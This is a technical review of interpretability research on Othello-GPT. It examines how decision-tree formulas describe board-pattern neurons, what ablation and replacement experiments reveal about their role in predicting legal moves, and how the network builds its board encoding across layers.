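Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, included facts about earlier moves and found the opposite trend. Zhang studied a six-layer model of six-by-six Othello and fitted trees not to neurons but to sparse features, which a second network extracts from the model's activations. The trees could use about 700 yes-or-no facts, including which squares had been played and what the last six moves were. Among features extracted from the MLPs, the share with an F1 above 0.99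 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. One first-layer feature is active until a player takes either of two specific squares near the centre. The two studies differ too much to compare their trends directly, but Zhang's result makes it likely that the early layers of Othello-GPT also contain simple rules that the board-based trees missed.

An R² of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard for calling a neuron a detector. If a neuron is either on or off, and rarely on, a formula predicting its activations has an R² of roughly precision times recall. A score of 0.7 corresponds to about 84% for each, so the formula would miss about one in six activations, and about one in six of its predicted activations would be false alarms. By the same calculation, the survey's F1 cut-offs of 0.99 and 0.9 correspond to R² values of about 0.98 and 0.81. The 913 neurons in layer 5 are not an updated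 count of the 610 pattern neurons.

However, the same cut-off can be too strict for neurons whose activation varies in strength. Suppose a neuron is on in 10% of positions, with activations of 2, 2, 6 and 10 equally often. A formula that identifies exactly those positions has an F1 of 1, but its R² is only 0.67, below the cut-off, because it does not predict how strongly the neuron activates when it is on.

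A decision tree can fit a neuron's activation better than such a formula because its leaves have different averages, which capture some of the variation in activation strength. Converting the active paths into an OR of ANDs discards those averages. The reported R² therefore measures the tree's fit, and the resulting formula may explain less.

### Comparing the trees with other descriptions

Singh and colleagues also tried two other methods, including lasso regression, which predicts a neuron's activation from a weighted sum of facts and penalizes the weights so that most become zero. Lasso can pick out the squares that matter, but it cannot express an AND. If three independent conditions each hold half the time, the best weighted sum explains only 43% of the variance in whether all three hold, and only 23% if each holds a third of the time. A decision tree with three splits explains all of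 the variance in both cases. When a tree fits a neuron much better than a lasso does, the neuron is probably combining conditions rather than just adding up separate evidence.

RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, produces an OR of ANDs directly. It builds one AND, sets aside the positions it covers, then builds another for the rest. Unlike the paths in a decision tree, the ANDs don't all have to start with the same condition. However, RIPPER only predicts whether a neuron is on or off, so it ignores how strongly the neuron activates.

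All three methods learn from the neuron's activity. Because the states of neighbouring squares are correlated, the methods may choose a square that the neuron doesn't use instead of a neighbouring one that it does. To check for this, the team compared the conditions with the neuron's input weights. They had probe directions for five properties of each square: mine, yours, empty, just flipped and just played. They calculated the cosine similarity between each direction and the input weights, and kept the properties whose similarity was more than two standard deviations from the mean. The neuron appears to take these properties as input.

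RIPPER's rules needed some processing before the team could compare them with this list, because a condition can appear in several rules of different importance. Each rule that contains a condition adds this amount to the condition's weight:

F1 / (number of conditions in the rule × rank^0.7)

Here F1 measures how well the rules predict when the neuron is active, and rank is the rule's place in the list. If F1 is 0.9, a condition that appears in the first rule, which has three conditions, and the second, which has four, gets a weight of 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44. The team kept conditions whose weight was at least two standard deviations above the mean.

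They measured the overlap between lists in two ways. Containment is the share of one list that also appears in the other. The Jaccard index is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If a formula has three conditions and all three appear in a list of 15 from the weights, the formula's containment is 100% but the Jaccard index is 20%.

Large gaps like this are expected. Five properties for each of 64 squares give 320 similarities, and if these followed a bell curve, about 15 would pass the two-standard-deviation cut-off even for a neuron that used no particular property. A low Jaccard index could therefore come from chance entries in the longer list. Checking whether that list contains the formula's conditions is a better test than the Jaccard index of whether the tree found squares the neuron uses.

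### What four questions leave out

A board pattern with n flanked discs has n + 2 conditions, so a path with four questions can express it exactly only if n is 1 or 2. Such patterns make up 596 of the 1,036 patterns (58%), or 532 of the 960 that can occur in a game (55%). Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give an AND of five conditions as an example of what their trees may not capture.

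These percentages probably overstate the effect on the scores, partly because short patterns are more common in games and partly because a path that omits a condition can still be nearly right. Suppose C0 is empty, D1 and E2 are yours, and G4 is mine, but the path does not check F3. C0 is legal if F3 is yours, because all three of your discs are flanked, and also if F3 is mine, because a shorter pattern on the same line is then present. For a neuron that covers every length of this line, the formula therefore fails only when F3 is empty.

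The limit matters more for a neuron that responds to lines in two directions. C0 is also legal if C1 is yours and C2 is mine, along the row. Each of the two patterns has three conditions, so either would fit in the tree alone, but together they need five questions. If C0 is empty and D1 is yours but E2 is not mine, the tree has used three questions to rule out the diagonal and needs two more to check the row. The 596 patterns are therefore the ones a tree could state if a neuron had only one pattern, and many neurons have several.

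Zhang allowed trees with up to ten questions per path and, for each feature, kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99. Most features that reached this score needed four questions or fewer, but in the second-to-last layer, 74% of the interpretable features needed between five and ten. Since the network computes legal moves in its late layers, a limit of four questions may be most restrictive in the layers that matter most for legality.

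Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees, to test whether they would do better than a single tree. The table gives the share of sparse features for which each method had an F1 above 0.9. A small share of features passed this threshold only with the single tree.

| Result | Features from the MLPs | Features from the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Both the single tree and the forest | 70.9% | 70.3% |
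| Only the forest | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |

Zhang concludes from these results that the main obstacle is a shortage of suitable facts to test, rather than the limits of a single tree. The residual-stream column supports this, but in the MLP column the two problems are equally common. MLP features are more comparable to Othello-GPT's neurons, so deeper trees and a wider choice of facts both seem worth trying.

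### The neurons without a good formula

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have an R² of 0.7 or less. Singh and colleagues think these neurons probably contribute to computations that are spread across many components or do not follow rules. On their reading, Othello-GPT combines rule-like processing based on the board encoding with more distributed, continuous processing. They add that some rules may become visible only when researchers study several neurons or attention heads together.

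This may be right, but a poor fit is weak evidence for it. Some of these neurons may follow rules that need more than four questions, and others may be reliable detectors whose activation varies in strength. Clock neurons probably score low too. A rule such as "active before move 10" is simple, but the trees had no question about the move number, and four questions about individual squares give only a rough idea of how full the board is. So 45% is best read as the share of layer 5 neurons that fit one kind of short formula, and the share that follow some rule could be considerably higher.

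Zhang attributes Singh and colleagues' limit of about 0.8 in R² to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron takes part in several unrelated ones. Zhang argues that extracting sparse features first makes F1 scores above 0.99 possible. The comparison is unfair because Zhang's trees could be deeper, had more facts available, and only had to predict whether a feature was active.

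Zhang also trained the trees on equal numbers of positions where the feature was active and inactive, which can raise F1 considerably if the test positions are balanced too. For example, a rule that catches every activation but gives a false alarm in 1% of inactive positions has an F1 of 0.995 on a balanced sample. If the feature is active in only 1% of ordinary positions, about half of the rule's positive predictions on them are false alarms, and its F1 drops to 0.67. Superposition may still be part of the explanation, but these scores do not establish that.

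### When a neuron is active and what it does

A formula describes when a neuron is active, but its effect on the rest of the network depends on its output weights, which the trees do not use. Singh and colleagues found this difference when they looked for neurons that respond to flips of the disc on G2. They ranked neurons by how well a tree for "G2 was flipped" matched their activity, then checked the output weights of the top four. Two push the board encoding towards "G2 is yours", as expected after a flip. The other two have different effects related to G2.

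In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Maar ran into a similar problem on a larger scale. Maar wrote rules for when a move flips discs along a line, and matched a neuron to a rule if its average activation differed by more than 0.17 when the rule applied. For each move, Maar then ablated every neuron in a layer except those matched to the rules that applied. If the matched neurons did the flipping, the board encoding should still have updated correctly, but it updated no better than when Maar ablated the whole layer. The exception was in later layers, where so many neurons matched that much of the layer stayed intact.

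This is only mild evidence against the idea that neurons carry out flip rules. A difference of 0.17 is small for neurons whose activations can reach several units. Maar thinks the criterion could have been stricter and does not rule out a bug in the code. The experiment had also worked for one neuron that Maar had examined by hand. But the result shows that a large set of matches based on activity can easily look convincing and then fail when the network has to rely on them. Singh and colleagues did ablate neurons that their trees had linked to particular patterns, which tests more directly what those neurons contribute.

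They also released a Python tool that links patterns in the game to neurons. A researcher can specify a pattern, such as one that makes a move legal along a diagonal, and get the neurons whose trees match it. Researchers can use the tool to choose neurons for an ablation, or to test whether a new interpretability method finds the same neurons without being given the rules of Othello. The tool is an imperfect reference for such tests because it inherits the limits of the trees. For example, a new method could correctly identify a detector for five flanked discs but appear to be wrong because no path with four questions can express that rule.

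## What changes when pattern neurons are removed or replaced

A neuron can detect a board pattern almost perfectly and still have no effect on the moves that Othello-GPT predicts. Its output may be too weak to matter, later layers may cancel it, or other neurons may supply the same information. To find out whether the network depends on the neuron, researchers have to change its activation and see what happens to the prediction.

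### Detecting a pattern and using it

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes concepts a language model merely encodes from concepts it uses. For example, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) describes neurons whose activity helped predict when a medical language model was hallucinating. Changing those neurons affected the model's answers, but changing random neurons had almost as large an effect (the difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero). Neurons that predicted hallucination better did not have larger effects.

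An ablation can also mislead in the other direction. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 neurons of a small language model to zero while it answered questions about capital cities. The neurons looked important, because the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on. There was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

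Othello-GPT also has neurons that are active at every move, and zeroing one of those could harm predictions for reasons unrelated to any board pattern. This is less likely for pattern neurons with a high F1, because they are off on most boards. Setting one to zero puts it in its usual state, as if its pattern were absent.

A control can test whether a neuron responds to a particular pattern. If the neuron promotes C0 because of a diagonal, ablating it should lower C0's score when that diagonal makes the move legal, and have much less effect when only a row does. Ablating a neuron that supports C0 in general would lower the score about equally in both cases.

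### Measuring a weakened move

Othello-GPT's training makes the damage hard to measure. The model should give each of K legal moves a probability of 1/K, so even if it stops predicting one of them entirely, that move's probability falls by only 1/K. That is 12.5 percentage points with eight legal moves and 5 with twenty.

Accuracy is even less sensitive. Singh and colleagues define a prediction as wrong if any illegal move is among the top K. They give three examples in which they ablated neurons that support D1:

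| D1's logit after ablation | Illegal moves | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 4.05 | about 2.19 | correct |
| 2.60 | about 2.26 | correct |
| 1.61 | some are higher than D1 | wrong |

In the first example, D1's logit had been 8.56. A fall of 4.51 divides its probability relative to any other move by 91. If eight moves had equal logits beforehand, D1's probability would drop from 12.5% to about 0.16%. The network would almost have stopped predicting a legal move, but D1 would still be six times as likely as an illegal move with a logit of 2.19, and the prediction would count as correct.

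The team therefore also measured how often the move keeps less than 10%, 5% or 1% of its original probability. With eight equally likely moves, the move's logit must fall by about 2.4, 3.1 and 4.7 respectively to reach these thresholds. Even the 4.51 drop from 8.56 to 4.05 would narrowly miss the 1% threshold.

### Removing one neuron at a time

The 2024 team that counted 610 pattern neurons also ablated them. For each neuron, they collected games containing any of its patterns and measured how much the ablation changed the probability of the move those patterns make legal. In layers 3 to 6, that probability fell by 1.5% on average, while the probabilities of the other squares changed by an average of 0.03%.

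The second figure would be small whether or not the neurons affect only their own moves, because probabilities must add up to 1. If one move loses 1.5 percentage points, the other 59 must gain 1.5 between them, an average of about 0.025 each. The average would be the same if one of those moves had gained 10 points and another had lost 8.5. The fall in the probability of the neuron's own move does support specificity, as does the fact that these neurons' output vectors point towards that move's logit.

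The effect on the target move is real but small. If eight legal moves are equally likely, a loss of 1.5 percentage points takes one from 12.5% to 11%, lowering its logit by about 0.14. That is far less than the gap between legal and illegal moves, so no single detector of average strength determines whether the model treats a move as legal, as one would expect after training with dropout.

### Suppression in the last layer

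Ablating a pattern neuron in layer 7 had the opposite effect, raising the probability of its move by 15% on average. This is because these neurons are active when the move whose patterns they detect is legal, and almost all of them have output vectors that strongly lower that move's logit (below −0.8 on the team's measure).

The team suspected that these neurons even out the distribution over legal moves, perhaps by correcting the extra score that a move gets when several lines make it legal. Suppose three legal moves reach layer 7 with logits of 8, 8 and 11, and every illegal move is far below them. Softmax would give the third move about 91% of the probability. If a layer 7 neuron lowers that move's logit by 3, the prediction improves, because all three moves then get a third each, which is the distribution that training rewards.

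The size of the effect fits this explanation. With eight legal moves, a rise from 12.5% to 27.5% requires a logit increase of only about 1, which is too small for the neuron to have been making a legal move look illegal. The effect is ten times as large as in layers 3 to 6, perhaps partly because no later layer can adjust to the change.

This is still a hypothesis, because the average increase of 15 points shows the direction of the effect but not its purpose. A direct test would check whether layer 7 neurons are more active when several lines make the same move legal, and whether ablating them makes the probabilities of legal moves less equal.

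### Removing all the detectors of one pattern

Because each neuron contributes little, Singh and colleagues ablated all the neurons that their decision trees linked to a pattern. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal towards the centre and the other along a row or column. Both patterns were equally far from the four centre squares, and they randomly chose which to target and which to use as the control. These steps prevent general differences between diagonals and rows or columns, or between central and outlying patterns, from being mistaken for an effect of the neurons.

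They then searched 500 test games for positions that contained the target pattern but not the control, and for positions that contained the control but not the target. In both groups, they set to zero the neurons whose formulas were true for the target pattern. If the formulas are right, the model's prediction of the move should get worse mainly in the first group.

| Measure | All 60 squares: target | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: target | 48 outer squares: control |
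|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Accuracy before | 0.99996 | 0.99999 | 0.99995 | 0.99998 |
| Accuracy after | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0.0059 | 0.0030 | 0.0016 | 0.00065 |
| Share below 10% of original probability | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share below 5% | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
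| Share below 1% | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

The effect is larger on the target pattern than on the control by every measure, which is good evidence that the network uses these neurons in the way their formulas suggest. In the abstract, the team describes the degradation as 5 to 10 times as strong as in the control. That matches the results for the outer squares at the 5% and 1% thresholds, where the ratios are 6 and 10. But the average fall in probability is only about twice as large as in the control, and accuracy stays above 99% in every column.

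Threshold measures often magnify a difference in averages because they count only extreme cases. Suppose the drops in logit for the outer squares followed two bell curves with the averages in the table, 1.85 and 0.68, and the same standard deviation of 1.7. About 4.7% of the target positions would then lose more than 4.7 units, compared with 0.9% of the controls. That is a ratio of about five, although the averages differ by a factor of only 2.7. The tenfold ratio correctly describes how often a move almost disappears, but it overstates the typical difference in damage.

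The damage is also uneven. Just over a third of the target positions for outer squares fell below 10% of their original probability. With eight legal moves, the logit must fall by at least 2.4, 3.1 and 4.7 to cross the three thresholds, so these positions must contribute at least 1.1 to the average fall of 1.85. In the remaining positions, the logit fell by at most about 1.1 on average. The prediction therefore seems to depend heavily on the selected neurons in some positions and relatively little in others.

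Ablation also lowered the move's logit in the control positions by about 0.7, which halves the move's odds. Some of this drop could be a general disturbance from zeroing several neurons at once. Some may also come from removing shared detectors that the model really uses in the control positions. Many pattern neurons respond to more than one pattern for the same move, and ablating a neuron that detects both the diagonal and the row should weaken the move in both groups. Ablating an equal number of random neurons in the same positions would help separate the two explanations.

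Results were weaker for the 12 squares around the centre, so the team also reported the outer 48 separately and suggested that the inner squares share more of their mechanisms. However, the averages for all 60 squares and for the outer 48 are slightly inconsistent. If both gave every square equal weight, the share of target positions below 1% for the inner squares would be negative (5 × 0.058 − 4 × 0.077 = −0.018). The averages probably weight squares by the number of positions, or come from separate runs with different random choices of pattern. Either way, subtraction can't give reliable figures for the inner squares.

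### Why most moves survive

For the outer squares, ablating the selected neurons lowered the logit by 1.85 on average. In the first D1 example, the logits of legal and illegal moves were about 6.4 apart, so if that gap is typical, the neurons contribute a little under a third of it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their account misses other mechanisms.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of positions. The team excluded positions with the control pattern, but the remaining positions could still contain other patterns that make the same move legal. If C0 is legal along both the target diagonal and a column, a network that follows the rules should still predict C0 after losing its diagonal detectors. Testing only positions where the target pattern alone makes the move legal would remove this problem and probably increase the measured effect.

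The selection may also have missed detectors. Each tree had at most four questions, and a query specifies only three squares, so the search may miss a neuron whose formula includes a fourth condition that the query does not determine. A detector for a longer line on the same diagonal, or one that a tree fits poorly, could remain active and keep the move's logit high.

Redundancy among neurons is a serious possibility because it is common in other models. In a second experiment, Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons that could switch a language model's answer to a two-step question, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one model, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer alone for 3 of the 10 questions whose answers the full group had changed. The same was true for 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 questions in two other models. So when one set of neurons produces an effect,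 another set may be able to produce it too.

The same exhaustive test would be practical in Othello-GPT, since a pattern with ten known detectors would have only 1,024 subsets to ablate. If the detectors compensate for one another, removing two together should lower the move's logit by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. If they contribute to the logit independently, the drops should add up. If the drops add up but total much less than the logit gap between legal and illegal moves, the rest of the signal must come from components outside the set.

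Later layers may also hide part of the effect of removing neurons. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that later components often compensate for part of an ablated attention head's function, though imperfectly and inconsistently. Nanda and colleagues suggested that Othello-GPT might repair itself in a similar way, because they had to edit the board encoding at several layers before the predictions changed. They also offered the simpler explanation that information already written by earlier layers might remain in the residual stream.

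Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no component needs to switch on for this to happen. In four language models, they varied the signal from one or two important neurons and measured how much later units contributed to the answer. Within the normal range of the signal, most followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × signal

When γ is negative, the unit always opposes the signal, but opposes it less as the signal shrinks. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

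Othello-GPT's layer 7 suppressors could partly offset the effect of ablating pattern detectors. Suppose the detectors for a move add 6 units to its logit and layer 7 subtracts a third of whatever they add, leaving 4. Ablating detectors that contribute 3 of those units leaves 3, and layer 7 then subtracts only 1, leaving 2. The move's logit falls by 2 units, although the ablated detectors had contributed 3. Holding the layer 7 neurons at their original activations during the ablation would show how much of the loss they offset.

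In the one case anyone has followed closely, however, restoring L5N1393 made a layer 7 neuron oppose C0 less, which added to the restored neuron's effect. Layer 7 may therefore contain some neurons that offset earlier detectors and others that reinforce them.

The network may also be able to find legal moves without using the board patterns. Late in the game, the correct moves can appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and Nanda and colleagues found that this still held when they checked only the squares needed to make each legal move playable. They suggest that the network combines whether a square is empty with simple cues, such as whether it is on the border or has the player's own discs around it. A rule like that would still support a move even if every detector for its pattern were removed.

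Finally, part of the prediction could come from small contributions by many neurons, none of which looks like a detector on its own. This possibility is the hardest to test because few specific predictions follow from it. It becomes more plausible if a large share of the logit remains after researchers account for other lines, missed detectors and compensation by layer 7.

Ablation gave a much cleaner result in a Sudoku network. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found 91 neurons in the final layer of an eight-layer transformer that respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, they replaced the activations of one cell's neurons with their averages. The logit for that cell's correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by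 0.66.

Several differences from Othello-GPT could account for the contrast. Each Sudoku cell has only one or two of these neurons. They are in the last layer, so no later layer can compensate, and the network was trained without dropout. They also detect the only condition under which looking at that cell alone is enough to determine its digit, whereas up to eight lines can each make an Othello move legal. The weaker effects in Othello-GPT are therefore compatible with real detectors that jointly identify legal moves.

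### Replacing neurons with their formulas

Ablation shows what the network loses without a neuron, but not whether a formula describes the neuron well enough to replace it. To test this, Singh and colleagues substituted their decision trees' predictions for all neurons with an R² above 0.7. They worked across whole layers, forwards from the first layer in one set of runs and backwards from the last in another. They left out layer 7, which simple rules explain poorly and which they think mainly cleans up the output.

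With trees replacing the neurons, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. The KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, stayed low. Removing the same neurons or fixing them at their average activations instead caused a sharp drop in performance, especially in layers 5 and 6.

The comparison with average activations is the most informative part of this experiment. An average is in effect a decision tree with no splits and an R² of 0, so both versions replace the activations of the same neurons and differ only in whether the replacements vary with the game. The sharp drop with averages shows that the network depends on the information in this variation, and the trees evidently supply enough of it. Ablating a large set of neurons also does far more damage than ablating the detectors of one pattern, as one would expect if the computation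 is spread across many neurons.

The trees replaced only part of the network, so the result does not show that formulas can replace its method for finding legal moves. In layer 5, the trees replaced 913 of 2,048 neurons and left the rest unchanged. The attention heads and layer 7 also worked as before. The remaining components could have corrected the trees' errors or done a substantial part of the computation themselves.

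The trees also had an advantage over the neurons they replaced because they used the true board. A real neuron has to use the network's own encoding of the board, which is incomplete in the early layers. Replacing early neurons with trees could therefore give the network correct information that it had not yet computed. The team also trained trees on the network's encoding, and these fitted the neurons about as well, but the interventions used the true board. Repeating the interventions with the trees trained on the encoding would be a fairer test of whether the network could work this way unaided.

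The experiment also did not test the readable formulas, which leave out how strongly a neuron is active. These on-off versions of the same rules might do worse than the trees, particularly if activation strength helps balance the probabilities of legal moves.

The experiment also did not compare the effect of removing rule-like neurons with that of removing an equal number of neurons that lack a good formula. If removing the neurons without a good formula did as much damage, the rule-like neurons would be necessary but not especially important. That comparison would help show how the work is divided among the neurons in layers 5 and 6.

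### Where the network settles which moves are legal

The most natural account of the pattern neurons is that those in layers 4 to 6 write directly to the logits and layer 7 adjusts the result. Maar reports an experiment in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* that complicates this account. The last MLP normally receives everything in the residual stream after layer 6, plus the output of layer 7's attention heads. Maar changed the input as follows:

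```
normal:  stream after layer 6 + layer 7 attention
changed: stream after layer 0 + layer 7 attention
```

This deletes everything that layers 1 to 6 wrote at the current position, including the pattern neurons' direct contributions to the logits. Those layers can then affect the output only through layer 7's attention heads, which still read the normal residual stream.

On 1,024 games, the changed network's top move was illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally, or roughly 37 errors in 60,000 positions instead of 4. The F1 score for predicting legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the changed network missed about one legal move in 26, compared with one in 143 normally. The F1 score is a better measure of the damage because finding one legal move is easier than finding them all. Even so, the network kept most of its ability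 without the direct route.

The stream after layer 0 can't explain this by itself. Linear probes read about 91% of squares correctly there, which leaves nearly six wrong on an average board. When Nanda and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer, the top move was illegal this often:

| Moves read after | Top move illegal |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 21.5% |
| Layer 1 | 15.2% |
| Layer 2 | 11.2% |
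| Layer 3 | 7.9% |
| Layer 4 | 4.9% |
| Layer 5 | 1.5% |
| Layer 6 | 0.4% |
| Layer 7 | 0.1% |

By the end of layer 6, the direct route nearly always produces a legal top move without layer 7, and in Maar's experiment layer 7 nearly always produces one when the direct route is removed. The two studies used different test sets, so their error rates are not strictly comparable, but together they suggest that the network has two largely sufficient ways to produce a legal top move. An ablation that weakens only one of them could easily leave the top move unchanged.

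Maar's result does not show that layers 1 to 6 are dispensable, because they ran normally and the attention heads could use everything they had computed at the current and earlier positions. Maar also tried replacing activity with averages in later layers at early positions in the game and in early layers at late positions, but performance did not hold up in the same way.

It is still unclear what the attention heads pass on. They could carry information about which moves are legal, which the pattern neurons have already computed. This fits the large direct effect that layer 7's attention has on the logits. Or they could carry a corrected version of the board, from which the last MLP computes the legal moves. That MLP has 2,048 neurons, enough for a second set of detectors. Almost all the known pattern neurons there lower the scores of legal moves, which is evidence against this second possibility,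 but the survey did not look for neurons that detect illegal moves and lower their scores.

Information from earlier positions is unlikely to be enough in either case. The latest move can make a square legal or illegal, as when changing H0 to G0 made C0 illegal, and no earlier position contains that move. The last MLP could compute some of these changes from the move, which is in the stream after layer 0. But it seems more likely that the heads also copy results from the current position, where the outputs of layers 1 to 6 already reflect the latest move.

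Combining the two kinds of experiment could settle the question. If ablating the pattern neurons of layers 4 to 6 made the predictions of Maar's changed network fail, the attention heads would have to be passing on those neurons' outputs. If the predictions stayed accurate, the last MLP would probably be computing legality from the board, and those neurons would be only one of the network's ways of finding a legal move.

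## How the board encoding is itself computed

A pattern neuron can only be as reliable as the board encoding it reads, and the network has to work out that encoding from a list of moves. Empty squares are easy to find because a filled square stays filled. Working out who owns each disc is much harder, because a disc can change owners many times. Whether a move flips it depends on who owned the other discs in the line at that moment, which depends on earlier flips. Garg's guess at the board, which left out flips, was wrong about nearly 13 of the 64 squares.

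### Eight layers for up to 60 moves

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update a single board move by move, as a program would. Information only moves forwards through the layers, so the attention heads in layer 3 can read what earlier positions held after layer 2, but not what those positions computed in later layers. If each layer could apply one move perfectly, the board after the first move would be ready after layer 0, and the board after the eighth move would be ready after layer 7, the last layer. Every later board would be wrong, and a game of 60 moves would need 60 layers.

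The same limit prevents a single component from working out all the flips. To find which discs the latest move flips, it would need the previous board, which depends on the flips it found one move earlier. But a layer can't read its own output from an earlier position, only the output of the layers before it. So any earlier boards the network uses are unfinished.

It also stops the network from reusing its pattern neurons, which would otherwise be ideal for the job. Suppose your opponent is about to play F5. From the opponent's point of view, the pattern "F5 empty, E4 yours, D3 yours, C2 mine" makes the move legal and specifies which discs it will flip along that diagonal. Combining the patterns at one position with the move that follows would give every flip. But the pattern neurons are mostly in layers 4 to 6, so the next position can't read them before layer 5, when its own board encoding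 should be almost complete.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a shortcut for tracking a series of shuffles, in which a transformer combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so six layers would be enough for 64 steps. This works because two shuffles in a row amount to another shuffle, which can be worked out without knowing the starting order. Othello moves are harder to combine because what a move flips depends on the board, so a description of two moves together would have to cover many different boards. The network might still use the shortcut for parts of the problem, but none of the circuits described below works this way.

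The encoding improves gradually across layers. The table gives the results of linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained separately for each layer. The last column is for a probe that predicts which discs the latest move flipped.

| After layer | Squares read correctly | Wrong squares per board | F1 for flipped discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 5.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 94.8% | 3.3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
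| 3 | 98.3% | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 99.0% | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 99.6% | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 99.5% | 0.3 | 0.96 |

The network also uses its record of flips. Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped, subtracted the "flipped" direction for that square, and compared the predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. The subtraction reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per case. Editing the disc's owner directly works better (0.10 errors), perhaps because the network has already stored the new owner separately before the edit.

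### Which squares are filled

Each playable square appears at most once in the list of moves, and the order of the moves doesn't affect which squares are filled. To work out which squares are empty, the network only has to collect the earlier moves in one place, which a single layer of attention can do. The probe for empty squares is right 76.8% of the time before layer 0's attention heads and 98.9% of the time after them, when it gets about 0.7 squares wrong on an average board.

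*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces the circuit in a set of 50 games. The network handles the latest move differently from earlier ones. The learned code that enters the network for the latest move already identifies the square. Layer 0 also seems to have one neuron for each playable square that is active only when that square is the latest move, such as L0N1442 for B3 and L0N1198 for B5. Each one pushes its square towards "not empty" more than 100 times as strongly as the average neuron in that layer. It is unclear why the network uses these neurons, since the code for the move could point towards "not empty" without them. Spare capacity is one possible explanation.

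For earlier moves, the information has to come through attention. Head 2 of layer 0 mainly copies the move played one step back, and head 3 the move played two steps back. Other heads attend to every second move, and the note conjectures that they supply the older ones. Heads 0 and 7 start one step back and head 6 starts two steps back. (The note's summary lists head 5 instead of head 6, but this looks like a slip. Nanda and colleagues sort the same heads into 1, 3 and 8 on one side and 4 and 7 on the other, which gives 0, 2 and 7 against 3 and 6 when counting from 0.)

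Nanda and colleagues also found evidence in the model's weights, which doesn't depend on which games are chosen. They calculated what a head in layer 0 would write if it attended to a given move, then compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for the square played. Using the best-matching head for each square, the average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would be an exact opposite. So when such a head attends to a move, its output roughly encodes that the move's square is not empty.

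Apart from the move-detecting neurons, this procedure is fairly general, with the same few heads handling all 60 squares. Wong found a less efficient arrangement in the six-by-six model. Head 5 of layer 2 attends to the move where a player took one specific square, D5 in Wong's labelling, or to the first move if nobody has taken it yet. The head then writes "filled" or "empty" for D5, and the direction for that one square accounts for over half of the variance in its output. This is puzzling because the small model already encodes which squares are empty after layer 0's attention. Wong could not explain the duplication and suggested ablating the head to see whether it matters.

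A comparison of two games supports treating emptiness and ownership as separate problems. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a transformer that learned both ordinary Othello and a variant with the same legal-move rule but different rules for flipping discs. The directions for "empty" were nearly identical for the two games. The directions for ownership differed most on the squares where the disc was most likely to have different owners in the two games. In the last layer, that probability explained 95% of the variation in how much the ownership directions differed.

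### A rule for one column

The best-understood ownership rule concerns the column below A4, a square on the top edge. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study that Lin and colleagues drew on for their survey, starts from one early position in which the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" or "yours" after layer 0, then correctly gives "yours" after layer 1.

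Most of this change comes from layer 1's MLP. It contributes −0.77 along the direction for "C4 is mine", while attention contributes +0.19 and everything earlier −0.07. The largest single contribution is from neuron L1N421, whose output weights push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Two neurons in layer 0 control it:

```
latest move is A4                      -> L0N260 on -> raises L1N421
latest move is A4, B4 is still empty   -> L0N377 on -> lowers L1N421
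L1N421 on                              -> B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours"
```

L0N377 suppresses L1N421 when B4 is empty. If a player has already taken B4, heads 1, 4 and 5 of layer 0 carry a strong negative signal from that move to the current position, which keeps L0N377 off and lets L1N421 activate. In the 50 games, L0N377 was active in exactly the five where A4 was played before B4. L1N421 also stayed off in one game where C4 was empty, so a similar mechanism presumably suppresses it in that case, though the case study does not trace it.

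Layer 0's attention heads, as well as the veto, help keep L1N421 off. The residual stream after layer 0 contributed 3.62 to the neuron's input in the first game, but only 0.79 in a game where B4 was empty. Layer 0's MLP, which contains L0N377, accounts for 1.70 of the drop, and the attention heads directly account for another 1.30. The code for the move offset a little of the drop. Since this compares only two games, some of the difference may have nothing to do with B4.

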